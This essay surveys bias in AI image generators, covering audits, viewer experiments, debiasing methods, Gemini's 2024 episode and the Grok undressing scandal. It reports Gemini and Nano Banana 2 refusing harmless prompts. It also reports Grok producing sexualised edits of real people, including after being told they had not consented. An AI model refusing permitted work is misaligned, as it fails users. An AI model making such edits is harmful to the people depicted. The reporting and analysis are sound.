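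*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) scored 1,200 pictures with a rubric for stereotypes. A rubric can capture clichéd costumes that a head count would miss, but someone has to judge which costumes are clichéd.

Image generators also make some groups look more attractive than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators with prompts that never mentioned looks, then scored the faces for attractiveness using software trained on human ratings. On both main measures, every generator's faces from prompts for white people scored as more attractive than its faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people.

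Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people, to check whether the scoring software simply rates white faces more favourably. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. Bias in the software could explain a gap the size of the one in photographs, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap is so much larger in generated pictures.

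### What people believe afterwards

An audit can show that a model draws people unevenly, but only an experiment can test whether the pictures change what viewers think. The earliest relevant experiments used image search. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio showed nearly 400 Americans pictures of people in obscure jobs, such as peruker (wigmaker). Some participants saw roughly equal numbers of men and women, and others saw about nine men for every woman.

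Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to guess that these workers were men. Balanced pictures reversed that guess, while mostly male ones left it unchanged. People who had seen balanced pictures were also more likely to pick a woman when choosing between a male and a female applicant. But the hiring choice was hypothetical, and most participants presumably knew nothing about perukers except what the pictures showed them. Pictures of doctors might have less effect, because people have met doctors throughout their lives.

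In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had more than 400 Americans look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images came away with stronger associations between jobs and genders than those who searched for text. The image group also showed more implicit bias (automatic associations that people may not be aware of) than a control group, and the difference was still there three days later. The effect was therefore more than a momentary impression, but the study doesn't show what years of exposure would do.

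Researchers have since run similar experiments with generated pictures. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the people in them were white men. Participants looked at sets of six real faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man about 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and about 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no comparable change. Participants made their choices during the same session, so the result is only weak evidence of a lasting change in beliefs.

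AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six generated pictures and then asked a factual question, such as what percentage of accountants in the United States are men. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures. Six pictures of male accountants, mathematicians or tailors raised estimates of how many people in those jobs are men. Pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men and of Middle Eastern women with covered heads also raised estimates of how common beards and headcovers are. Six pictures of white chefs, dietitians or journalists did not significantly change estimates of how many people in those jobs are white. More varied pictures lowered the estimates on all four questions, and it didn't matter whether participants thought the pictures came from AI or from an artist.

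These changes may reflect ordinary reasoning more than prejudice. Someone who sees six pictures of accountants, all men, and has no better information might sensibly raise their estimate of the share of accountants who are men. The estimate may be wrong, and a careers adviser who relied on it could do damage, but it isn't the same as thinking that women are bad at accounting. The researchers also asked their question straight after showing the pictures, so participants could easily have guessed that the two were connected.

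Sim and colleagues measured something closer to prejudice. Across three experiments, 1,881 participants used what they believed was a prototype image generator. The researchers controlled how many men and women it showed as physicists, nurses and so on. Participants then sorted words as quickly as they could, in a test of how strongly they associated brilliance with men. A score of 0 means no association either way.

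| Pictures shown in the first experiment | Average implicit bias |
| --- | --- |
| Objects only | 0.20 |
| Everyone of the stereotyped gender | 0.18 |
| Three in four of the stereotyped gender | 0.15 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.22 |
| Everyone of the opposite gender | 0.10 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't increase implicit bias. Pictures that reversed the stereotype reduced implicit bias compared with pictures of objects, but the effect was small (0.29 standard deviations). In the second experiment, reversed pictures reduced bias compared with using no image generator (0.11 against 0.18), but the difference from pictures of objects wasn't significant. In the third, they had no effect. None of the pictures in the first experiment changed what participants openly said about men, women and brilliance.

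Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure may be too little to increase a bias that is already strong. If so, one more picture of a male physicist does little additional damage because people have already seen so many, though the overall pattern could still be harmful. The researchers also found that people who used image generators more often held more sexist views, but this is only a correlation and may reflect who likes these tools rather than their effect on users.

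Alvero and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how people treat job applicants, though their study concerns beauty rather than stereotypes. They asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some applicants had ordinary photographs, some had retouched ones, and some had AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Every participant also assessed the same 12 applicants, who had photographs of real people. Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces sent 72.5% of these 12 to interview, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the 12 as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

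A loss of about five interviews per 100 applicants would matter a great deal if it happened in real hiring. But this was a single session with an imaginary job, and Alvero and colleagues deliberately chose unusually attractive faces. The generated faces also differed from the photographs in polish and in other ways, so attractiveness may not explain the result. The people who lost out were those compared with the generated faces, so looking for harm only among the people portrayed could miss them.

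These experiments show that pictures can quickly change people's guesses about who does a job. The evidence that stereotyped pictures deepen prejudice is weaker, and none of the experiments looked at real hiring decisions. In several of them, pictures that contradicted a stereotype had a clearer effect than pictures that confirmed it. This suggests that a model that draws physicists only as men may do harm mainly by leaving an existing belief unchallenged.

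### Does a harm need a measurable effect?

If better experiments found that the pictures had no effect on anyone's behaviour, then on a strict reading of Feinberg the pictures would be at most offensive, because nobody's interests would have suffered. An advantage of this view is that a company would have to point to a consequence before calling a picture harmful, and could not use the word for whatever its staff disliked.

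In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024), Jennifer Chien and David Danks argue that definitions of representational harm focus too narrowly on behaviour and should also cover harm to what people think and feel. A girl who sees only male physicists and stops picturing herself as one has lost something, even if she never considered applying for a physics course and so behaves no differently. Researchers could still look for this kind of harm with interviews and psychological tests.

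Offence is also a feeling, so counting every bad feeling as harm would erase the distinction between offence and harm, and with it any reason to permit a tasteless cartoon. A narrower version of Chien and Danks's idea avoids this by counting only changes that affect how a person can live, such as a lasting loss of confidence or ambition. Brief annoyance at a picture of a lawyer wouldn't count, but the third-grader's conclusion about lawyers might if she kept believing it.

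Jared Katzman and colleagues focus even less on measured effects in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which is about software that labels photographs. They distinguish stereotyping a group from demeaning it or erasing it. In 2015, Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black friends as gorillas. Nearly everyone would condemn that label without experimental evidence of its effects, because it repeats an old claim that Black people are less than human. Waldron would say that the claim attacks their standing as equals, whether or not a particular viewer believes it.

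Katzman and colleagues' categories refer to what a label or picture conveys about a group, which people can assess without asking who is upset. An ape caricature demeans Black people even if no Black person who sees it is upset. By the same reasoning, a group's anger doesn't make an accurate and respectful picture demeaning. A sceptic can object that these categories just rename serious insults, but that objection is strongest when the only evidence of harm is that someone felt insulted.

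I find this convincing for pictures that demean people, but much less so for uneven representation. A caricature is objectionable on its own, but a picture of a white male lawyer isn't. The absence of Black lawyers shows only across a whole series of pictures, which no single user may ever see. The objection to the series depends on how it affects people's expectations and chances, so evidence of effects matters more here. Weak evidence doesn't settle the question in the company's favour, since a 15-minute experiment could easily miss the effect of thousands of pictures over a childhood. But it's a reason to describe the harm as likely or possible rather than established.

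Katzman and colleagues also warn that reducing one kind of harm can increase another. Google's Nano Banana 2, which often returned no picture for requests about race, may be an example. Refusing to draw a group avoids demeaning caricatures, but frequent refusals also keep that group out of ordinary pictures.

### Stereotypes that nobody requested

A user who asks for "a Frenchman" may get the beret and baguette that would suit a request for "a stereotypical Frenchman". Susan Hao and colleagues introduced the term "harm amplification" in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) for cases in which a model adds harmful content that the prompt didn't ask for. They propose judging a picture in relation to its prompt, because a picture that looks bad may be what the user requested. They also compared how often models amplify harm for women and for men.

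Some details that image generators add, such as a beret, are fairly harmless, but others are worse. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for pictures of a terrorist, most of the people looked Middle Eastern and none looked white. Most of the people it drew as criminals or as poor looked Black. The prompts were negative, but they didn't specify a race. In the study by Xu and colleagues, image generators also gave blind people blindfolds, and the people who wrote the prompts had to look at the results.

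If the user asked for the stereotype, the company has to consider the purpose, as with the caricature of a Chinese immigrant. OpenAI treats "A stereotypical Indian person" as a prompt that specifies who should appear, and counts changing the person's race as an error.

If the model added the stereotype, the user's purpose doesn't matter, and refusing the request would punish the user for something they didn't request. As with unrequested gore, even Feinberg's offence test gives the company a reason to act. Only the company can fix the model, although it can overcorrect, as Google did in 2024 when Gemini generated images of people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War.

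Test results can mislead if they mix stereotypes that users request with ones that the model adds unprompted. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested for harmful stereotypes with prompts that deliberately asked for them, so their results don't measure how often a model adds one to an ordinary request. To measure that, a company would need to test innocent prompts and check the images for stereotypes that weren't requested.

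Even then, a check on individual pictures would catch a blindfold but miss some of the patterns found in audits. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew cleaners and security guards mostly as Black. A respectful portrait of a Black cleaner contains nothing harmful to detect, and blocking it would also be insulting. The company can see the problem only by comparing many pictures of cleaners with many pictures of doctors, and must correct the model because no individual picture warrants refusal.

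## Whom should a model draw when the prompt does not say?

A company that wants to correct its model's pictures of cleaners and doctors has to decide whom the corrected pictures should show. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Women made up 77% to 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Women are 33% of American chief executives and about half of the country's residents, so the same result can look like progress or a new bias. These models wrote text, but image generators raise the same problem.

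### "A nurse" under six standards

About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, according to recent Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates. The table shows what a model would draw if it followed each standard exactly.

| Standard | Women per 100 nurses | Complaint it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Unknown outside the company | The model repeats the habits of photographers and picture libraries |
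| Current workforce | About 87 | Boys may conclude that nursing isn't for them |
| Resident population | About 51 | Half of American nurses aren't men |
| Equal shares | 50 | The same, and for race the result depends on how the company groups people |
| User's location | Depends on local figures | Users mostly see people like their neighbours |
| User's own answer | Whatever the user wants | Many users just want a quick picture |

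Following the training data isn't neutral, even though it spares developers from choosing the proportions themselves. Web pictures of nurses often show people posing for material such as hospital brochures, not a representative sample of the profession, and the company's filters remove some pictures before training. Models also distort the proportions in their data. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly men after training on a roughly even mix of men and women.

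Matching the workforce best suits a user who wants realism, but a set of four pictures of nurses would show only women about 57% of the time (0.87⁴). Zheng and colleagues also point out that workforce figures reflect past training, hiring and discrimination, so a company needs a reason to reproduce them. A hospital illustrating a report on its shortage of male nurses has such a reason, but a children's author who needs a nurse for a story probably doesn't.

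Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population as the benchmark. They argue that an invented nurse isn't a sample of real nurses, so each person who lives in the place should count equally. They present this as a premise that others may reject, and anyone who wants generated nurses to match the demographics of real nurses will do so.

Matching the resident population and giving each group an equal share produce almost the same mix for gender, but not for race. Census Bureau figures for 2024 put the population at 57.5% non-Hispanic white, 20.0% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other. Equal shares would give each of these groups 20% of the pictures, so each Asian resident would count about nine times as much as each white one. If the company then split "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, the combined Asian share would rise from 20% to 33%, though the population hadn't changed.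 In Zheng and colleagues' tests, scoring the same answers against equal shares instead of population shares changed a model's individual scores by an average of 0.279 to 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it eventually wanted to fit pictures from underspecified prompts to the user's location. In Maine, where about nine in ten residents are white, a Somali nurse would then rarely see anyone like herself in these pictures. The user's location may also differ from the audience's, as when a designer in Maine has a client in Atlanta. The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users* describes a feature that already bases pictures on a user's Google account data. A default based on someone's photographs might suit them better than one based on their state, but it would also tend to show them the kinds of people they already know.

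A chatbot could ask the user what the nurse should look like, but that doesn't work when a program orders a thousand pictures overnight. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that lets the user choose a standard in advance. A language model looks up the relevant figures and cites its sources. In the paper's example for "doctor", the figures are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a batch of 20 would have 11 white doctors, 4 Asian, 1 Black and 4 others. If the language model finds no reliable figures, as with "a happy person", the system aims for equal shares of six skin tones.

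Nizam and Davis tested this on 36 prompts and four older image generators, and skin tones moved in the intended direction. They acknowledge that their system would follow a prejudiced target if a user chose one.

### Three ways to change the default

The easiest method is to change the prompt. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that described a person, such as "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. The aim was for the pictures to reflect "the diversity of the world's population" more accurately. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". But some users asked for a person holding a sign, without saying what was on it, and reported getting signs that read "black" or "female". This suggests that OpenAI's software was adding these words to prompts.

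If so, the software would handle a prompt for "a nurse" roughly as follows. It checks that the prompt describes a person and leaves race or gender open. It picks a description at random, such as "Asian man", with odds that depend on the company's chosen standard. It then adds those words to the prompt and sends the result to the image generator. The user sees the picture but not the added words.

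OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the starting rate, and pictures can be varied without matching the world's population. About six in ten people live in Asia, yet in OpenAI's 2025 tests of its next model, DALL-E 3, only 7% of the people shown were East Asian, and none were Indian or Southeast Asian.

Image generators are good at following details added to a prompt. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) aimed for professional headshots in which 16 combinations of gender, age and race appeared equally often. With one model, two kinds of prompt that didn't name a combination produced only three and five of the 16 in 1,000 pictures. Prompts that named the combination produced all 16, and 97.4% of the pictures matched the combination named.

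The random choice of whom to draw is better left to ordinary code. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked language models to write image prompts in census proportions and concluded that the models struggle to sample from a given distribution.

A company can also rebalance the training data. Suppose 87% of the nurses in a collection are women and the company wants an even split. It can weight each picture by the target share divided by the current share, which gives pictures of men a weight of 3.85 (0.50 ÷ 0.13) and pictures of women a weight of 0.57 (0.50 ÷ 0.87). OpenAI used the same principle to undo the effects of its filters on DALL-E 2. Correcting the original collection is harder, because someone has to choose a target for every occupation and label the people in every picture. OpenAI called it "a difficult sociotechnical task" and left it unsolved. Counting a small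 number of male nurses nearly four times each may also teach the model to draw the same few men.

The remaining option is to train the model further after its main run, on a smaller set of chosen examples. These might pair "a nurse" with pictures of many different people. Other methods generate a batch of pictures, measure how far it is from a target, and adjust the model to narrow the gap. In 2025 OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples at this stage. Further training can also teach a model when variety would be wrong, if the examples include such cases. But a company can't check what the model has learned as easily as it can read a list of added words, so it may discover a mistake only after release.

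### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the pictures showed almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations and other non-white people. Gilliard (2024) wrote in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* that when users pressed it further, Gemini seemed to resist drawing white people at all.

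Google apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", as reported in The Verge's *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). On 22 February it stopped Gemini from generating people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

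Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on a model called Imagen 2, to show a range of people. Users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that users who ask for a Black teacher or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

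The first explanation accounts for the Vikings, and the second for the apparent resistance to drawing white people. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning added words to prompts, changed the model or both, so outsiders couldn't tell which part had failed.

Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers offended many people, but few viewers can have believed that the German army of 1943 looked like that. A child who asked for Vikings for a school project could more easily have been misled. The soldier pictures also confuse who persecuted whom, because they show Black and Asian people in the uniform of a racist regime. Gemini's refusals to draw white people are easier to condemn. If it would draw a Black teacher but not a white one, it gave users a worse service because of race, whatever Google intended.

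Google brought back Gemini's pictures of people after six months. In *New in Gemini*, published on 28 August 2024, it promised paying users early access over the following days, starting in English. It said it had made technical improvements, written better tests and done more red teaming. Gemini still wouldn't draw photorealistic identifiable people, children, or excessively violent or sexual scenes. By early February 2025, Google had extended the feature to Docs, Gmail and its other office software (Google, 2025). Tess Ryan, a technology writer, reported that free users in the United States began to get it that month, a year after the original launch.

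Google doesn't seem to have found a stable middle ground. In Balestri's January 2026 test of neutral prompts, software classified none of the people drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as Black. The test used Google's developer interface, and the Gemini app may handle prompts differently. The newer Nano Banana 2 often returned no picture for requests about race in IMPLICIT-Bench, and seems to show the same excessive caution that Raghavan had described two years earlier.

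### Teaching a model when not to vary

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built a test that penalises both too little variety and too much. It has 60 prompts. Some, such as "farmer", leave race and gender open, while others, such as "nun" or "samurai", largely settle one of them. The researchers calculate two scores:

precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown

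recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that belong.

With four racial groups, a model that draws only Western farmers scores 1 on precision, because Western farmers exist, but 0.25 on recall, because it leaves out the other three groups. A model that draws samurai from all four groups scores 1 on recall but 0.25 on precision, because only one of the groups is historically accurate. Gemini made roughly this second mistake when it drew Vikings.

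Nearly all the models Friedrich and colleagues tested had high precision, but many had low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but was the most likely to add variety where it didn't belong. They then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding random genders and races to every prompt also produced unwarranted variety. The best method asked a language model several times which people would fit the prompt, then rewrote the prompt to match the majority answer. It beat Firefly on both precision and recall.

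The test has only sixty prompts, and some of its answers are debatable. It counts a female US president as an error because there hasn't been one, but a user might have a future president in mind.

Language models can also introduce bias when they interpret prompts. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image generators that use a language model to read the prompt with four that use simpler software. Those with language models followed prompts better but drew less varied people. The system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the language model, seems to be part of the cause, because removing it weakened the association between jobs and genders before the generator drew anything. Specifying one trait could also narrow the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

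Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, has the language model identify which stereotypes a prompt might trigger and then write new hidden instructions that leave the user's stated choices alone. This reduced the skew and took 5% more computation on one model and 23% more on another. However, Park and colleagues measure bias as distance from equal shares, so a model whose images of nurses matched the American nursing workforce would score badly.

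Pictures of groups need a different correction. If software applies one instruction to a group of nurses, it may turn them all into Asian men. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a method that locates each person partway through generation and adjusts their demographic traits separately. The method produced mixed groups on two open-weight models with little loss of image quality.

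### OpenAI's test for ahistorical pictures

A year after the Gemini episode, OpenAI published results from a test of whether its models drew people with the expected traits when the prompt already implied them, as "the founding fathers" does. DALL-E 3 did so 92% of the time and GPT-4o's image generator did so 97% of the time. OpenAI considered the test essentially solved. It didn't say how many prompts the test contained, and neither of its 2026 system cards reports a new result.

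A model can also score highly because its images lack variety. One that could draw only white men would get a perfect score on the founding fathers. DALL-E 3 scored 92% while drawing 90% of unspecified individuals as white, so its score means little without a measure of variety.

When the user does specify the traits, OpenAI's rule is that the model should follow the prompt "even if that means being historically inaccurate". A theatre company can therefore ask for a poster showing Black founding fathers and get it. The same picture was a mistake in Gemini, but here it is legitimate fiction because the user chose it.

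The test also included the prompt "A stereotypical Indian person", and OpenAI reasonably counts a change of race as an error. The user named a nationality and asked for a stereotype, perhaps for a lesson on how Hollywood portrays Indians. A picture of someone of another race would be useless, and a refusal would suggest that there is something wrong with depicting Indians. If the prompt were only "an Indian person" and the model drew a snake charmer, it would be adding a stereotype the user had not requested.

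But keeping the person Indian is only part of a good response. OpenAI expects no variation in its test, yet the prompt leaves gender, age, religion and clothing open, and in American usage "Indian" may mean Native American. The model has to choose a stereotype, and some are much worse than others. A man in a turban at a wedding is a cliché, but a filthy man running a telephone scam expresses contempt, and a user who wants to taunt a colleague may want that. OpenAI's ban on hateful content about protected groups would still apply, so the model could draw the wedding picture and refuse the scam picture. Asking what the picture is for would help in doubtful cases, though a user can lie.

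### Is correction a distortion?

Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", as Eastern Mirror (2024) reported. Conservative commentators said that a "woke" agenda was rewriting history and discriminating against white people. The pictures don't prove such an agenda, since an adjustment designed for prompts about unspecified people, such as someone walking a dog, would produce the same result if it were carelessly applied to prompts about Vikings.

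The critics have a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A company that turns "a nurse" into "a nurse, Asian man" without telling the user has replaced the user's words with its own idea of what society should look like, and it does this to millions of people at once. If 87% of nurses are women and the company's images show 50%, it also gives a false impression of the profession.

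People who favour correction reply that leaving a default uncorrected is also a choice. Balestri calls a model's picture of an unspecified human "a normative statement about what constitutes a 'default' person". There is good evidence that no untouched default exists. OpenAI's filters made the chief executives in its images almost all male before the company tried to correct anything. In Balestri's tests, OpenAI's model drew mostly men and Google's mostly women from the same prompts, so they can't both match the real world. Defaults may also affect viewers, since experiments show that pictures can shift people's guesses about who does a job.

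This reply shows that companies can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't justify any particular choice. If the prompt says only "a nurse", no single picture is inaccurate, so a company can reasonably show a range. A picture of a German soldier of 1943, however, can get the history wrong. The complaint about secrecy applies in both cases and is easy to fix. A company could show users the words it added and publish the standard behind them, much as Nizam and Davis's system records its target. Mucher and colleagues similarly report how far each model departs from census figures and leave public institutions to decide what is fair. A school that disliked a model's defaults could then change the target or buy a different product.

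## When does altering a real person's photograph become abuse?

When a user uploads a photograph, the user rather than the company decides whom the model depicts, and that person may never find out. The most widely condemned result is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual picture of a real person, authentic or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Software can produce one by nudification, which is altering a photograph so that the person in it appears undressed. Abuse is harder to judge when the person in the altered picture is still clothed, or when no viewer could think the picture was genuine.

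### Undressing by public reply

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that people on the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. A user would reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and type something like "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. Nudification apps had existed for years, but their users had to share the pictures themselves.

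The requests multiplied in December. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), X limited image-making by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The group complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". People who didn't pay could still use a separate editing button on X, or Grok's own app and website. On 14 January,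 X announced that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, though the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that this applied only where such pictures are illegal.

The share of images from Grok's public account that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half in AI Forensics' December sample to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January, so much of the fall came before the second announcement could have had any effect. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and got Grok to undress him on X, in the app and on the website, which didn't require an account.

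The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters also tested Grok, from 14 to 16 January and again on 27 and 28 January, with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The reporters invented stories in which the person pictured hadn't consented, and often added that the person was shy or had survived abuse. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts (82%) and 29 of a later 43 (67%). With so few trials, the fall could be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. One reporter asked for pictures of a colleague in a bikini to show around the office, and Grok made more even after being told that the man had seen them and was crying. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests.

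IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The pictures disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Researchers told WIRED that newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. Lawsuits were still being filed at the end of the year. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) covers two by state attorneys general, and MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) covers a later one about sexual images of real children.

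### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok produced range from a few hundred requests an hour to three million images in 11 days, mainly because people counted different things. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for AI Forensics, analysed a sample that ended just as the surge began. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an estimate by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Center for Countering Digital Hate scaled up the results of a random sample, using a total that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million images.

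| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, in 20,000 images | 53% of images |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to put someone in a bikini | 102 requests |
| Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, estimated from 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
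| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid, in 20,000 images | 65%, or 3 million |

The three largest estimates are closer than they look. Conger and colleagues' figure averages about 8,300 images an hour and the Center's about 11,400, compared with Oh's 6,700. Reuters' figure averages only about 600 an hour, but it covers only bikini requests, and Grok fully complied with as few as 21 of the 102 requests.

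The gap between 41% and 65% is too large to be sampling error, which would be under one percentage point in a random sample of 20,000. The Center included men, children and ordinary swimwear, while Conger and colleagues looked only at women and tried to be conservative. The Center's estimate for children is less certain because it scaled up 101 sexualised images to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a generated picture adds more error.

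Most of Bouchaud's sample predates Musk's post, and more than half of the images in it already showed people in minimal clothing. The post therefore seems to have increased the number of such images much more than their share of all images.

None of the counts measured consent, so they would include a bikini picture of an invented woman or Musk's picture of himself. Bouchaud found that when someone mentioned Grok in a reply, the original post belonged to another person 97.5% of the time, but those mentions include ordinary questions as well as picture requests. The counts also leave out pictures that humiliate someone without being sexual. They show that sexualised edits were extremely common, but give only a rough idea of how many wronged someone.

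### Bikinis, bruises, swastikas and hijabs

Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture as a ballerina. Under one of these posts, other users asked Grok to put the girl in a tiny bikini, to dress her in an SS uniform, and to make her "into an obese orc with Down syndrome". Grok did all three. A rule against nudity might cover the bikini image if the company interpreted it broadly, but it would not cover the orc image, which mocks disabled people as well as the girl.

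A bikini is not shameful, but using AI to put a woman in one without her consent takes away her choice of which pictures of herself to post and who may see them. Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes an anonymous plaintiff who posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and woke the next day to find that Grok had published a bikini version. She feared that her employer or colleagues would see it. Although the model had invented the body, they might well have taken the image for a photograph she had posed for.

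Some users asked for injuries. Woman & Home's *Are you at risk of being 'digitally stripped'?* quotes a prompt asking for blood, visible scars or bruises and a "forced smile", and mentions a picture of a woman with cigarette burns. A commentary from the University of Oxford refers to women tied up and gagged. Nobody would object if an actor wanted bruises added to her own photograph before an audition. But if a stranger adds them to her photograph and posts the result beneath it, she has to wonder whether he would like to injure her in person, so the picture works as a threat however much clothing she has on.

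Ashley St. Clair, a Jewish writer who has a child with Musk, is suing xAI over pictures of her, including one in a bikini with swastikas on it. She says that when she reported the pictures, X first replied that they broke no rule. The swastika picture exposes no more of her than any other bikini picture would. Most of its cruelty depends on knowing who she is, and the same design on a fictional neo-Nazi in a comic would be satire.

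WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January and found that in about 5%, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added such clothing to her. Saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common. A test for nudity would not flag an added burqa, because it covers more skin.

In October 2026 the Guardian asked chatbots to remove a hijab from a picture of a woman. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied, and that Gemini uncovered her hair when asked to make her look more western. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok would not remove a dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that taking off a dress exposes the body, while taking off a hijab only changes a head covering. A later reply included an admission that uncovering someone's hair can violate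 her privacy or religious practice. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

The woman in the test picture was AI-generated, so the edit wronged nobody, and a Muslim woman might use the same prompt on a photograph of herself. But ChatGPT's explanation would be no better if the photograph showed a real woman who never uncovers her hair in front of strangers. An invented picture of her hair would expose her much as an invented picture of their chests would expose most women.

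### Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in a federal court in California on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her allegations, which no court has yet tested.

She says that around 2 January she found explicit versions of a photograph she had posted of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Several accounts had asked Grok for them, and Grok had posted them beneath the original. Some showed her in bikinis or lingerie, and one removed both her hijab and her original outfit. Others showed a racial slur and a derogatory word written on her forehead. She argues that the removal of her hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and targeted her religious identity.

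Al-Khatahtbeh reported the pictures at once. She says X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She went to the police the next day, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private. X had removed or hidden more of the pictures by 20 March, but some were still public.

The complaint makes seven claims. One relies on a California statute about sexually explicit material created or substantially altered by digital means. Two allege that Grok is a defective product, one because of its design and the other because xAI gave inadequate warnings. Three allege negligence in designing and running Grok, in carrying out a task the companies had taken on, and in causing emotional distress. The last alleges intentional infliction of emotional distress. Al-Khatahtbeh also alleges that xAI skipped standard precautions, including filters on training data, prompts and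 finished pictures, red teaming, and a process for removing reported pictures within 48 hours.

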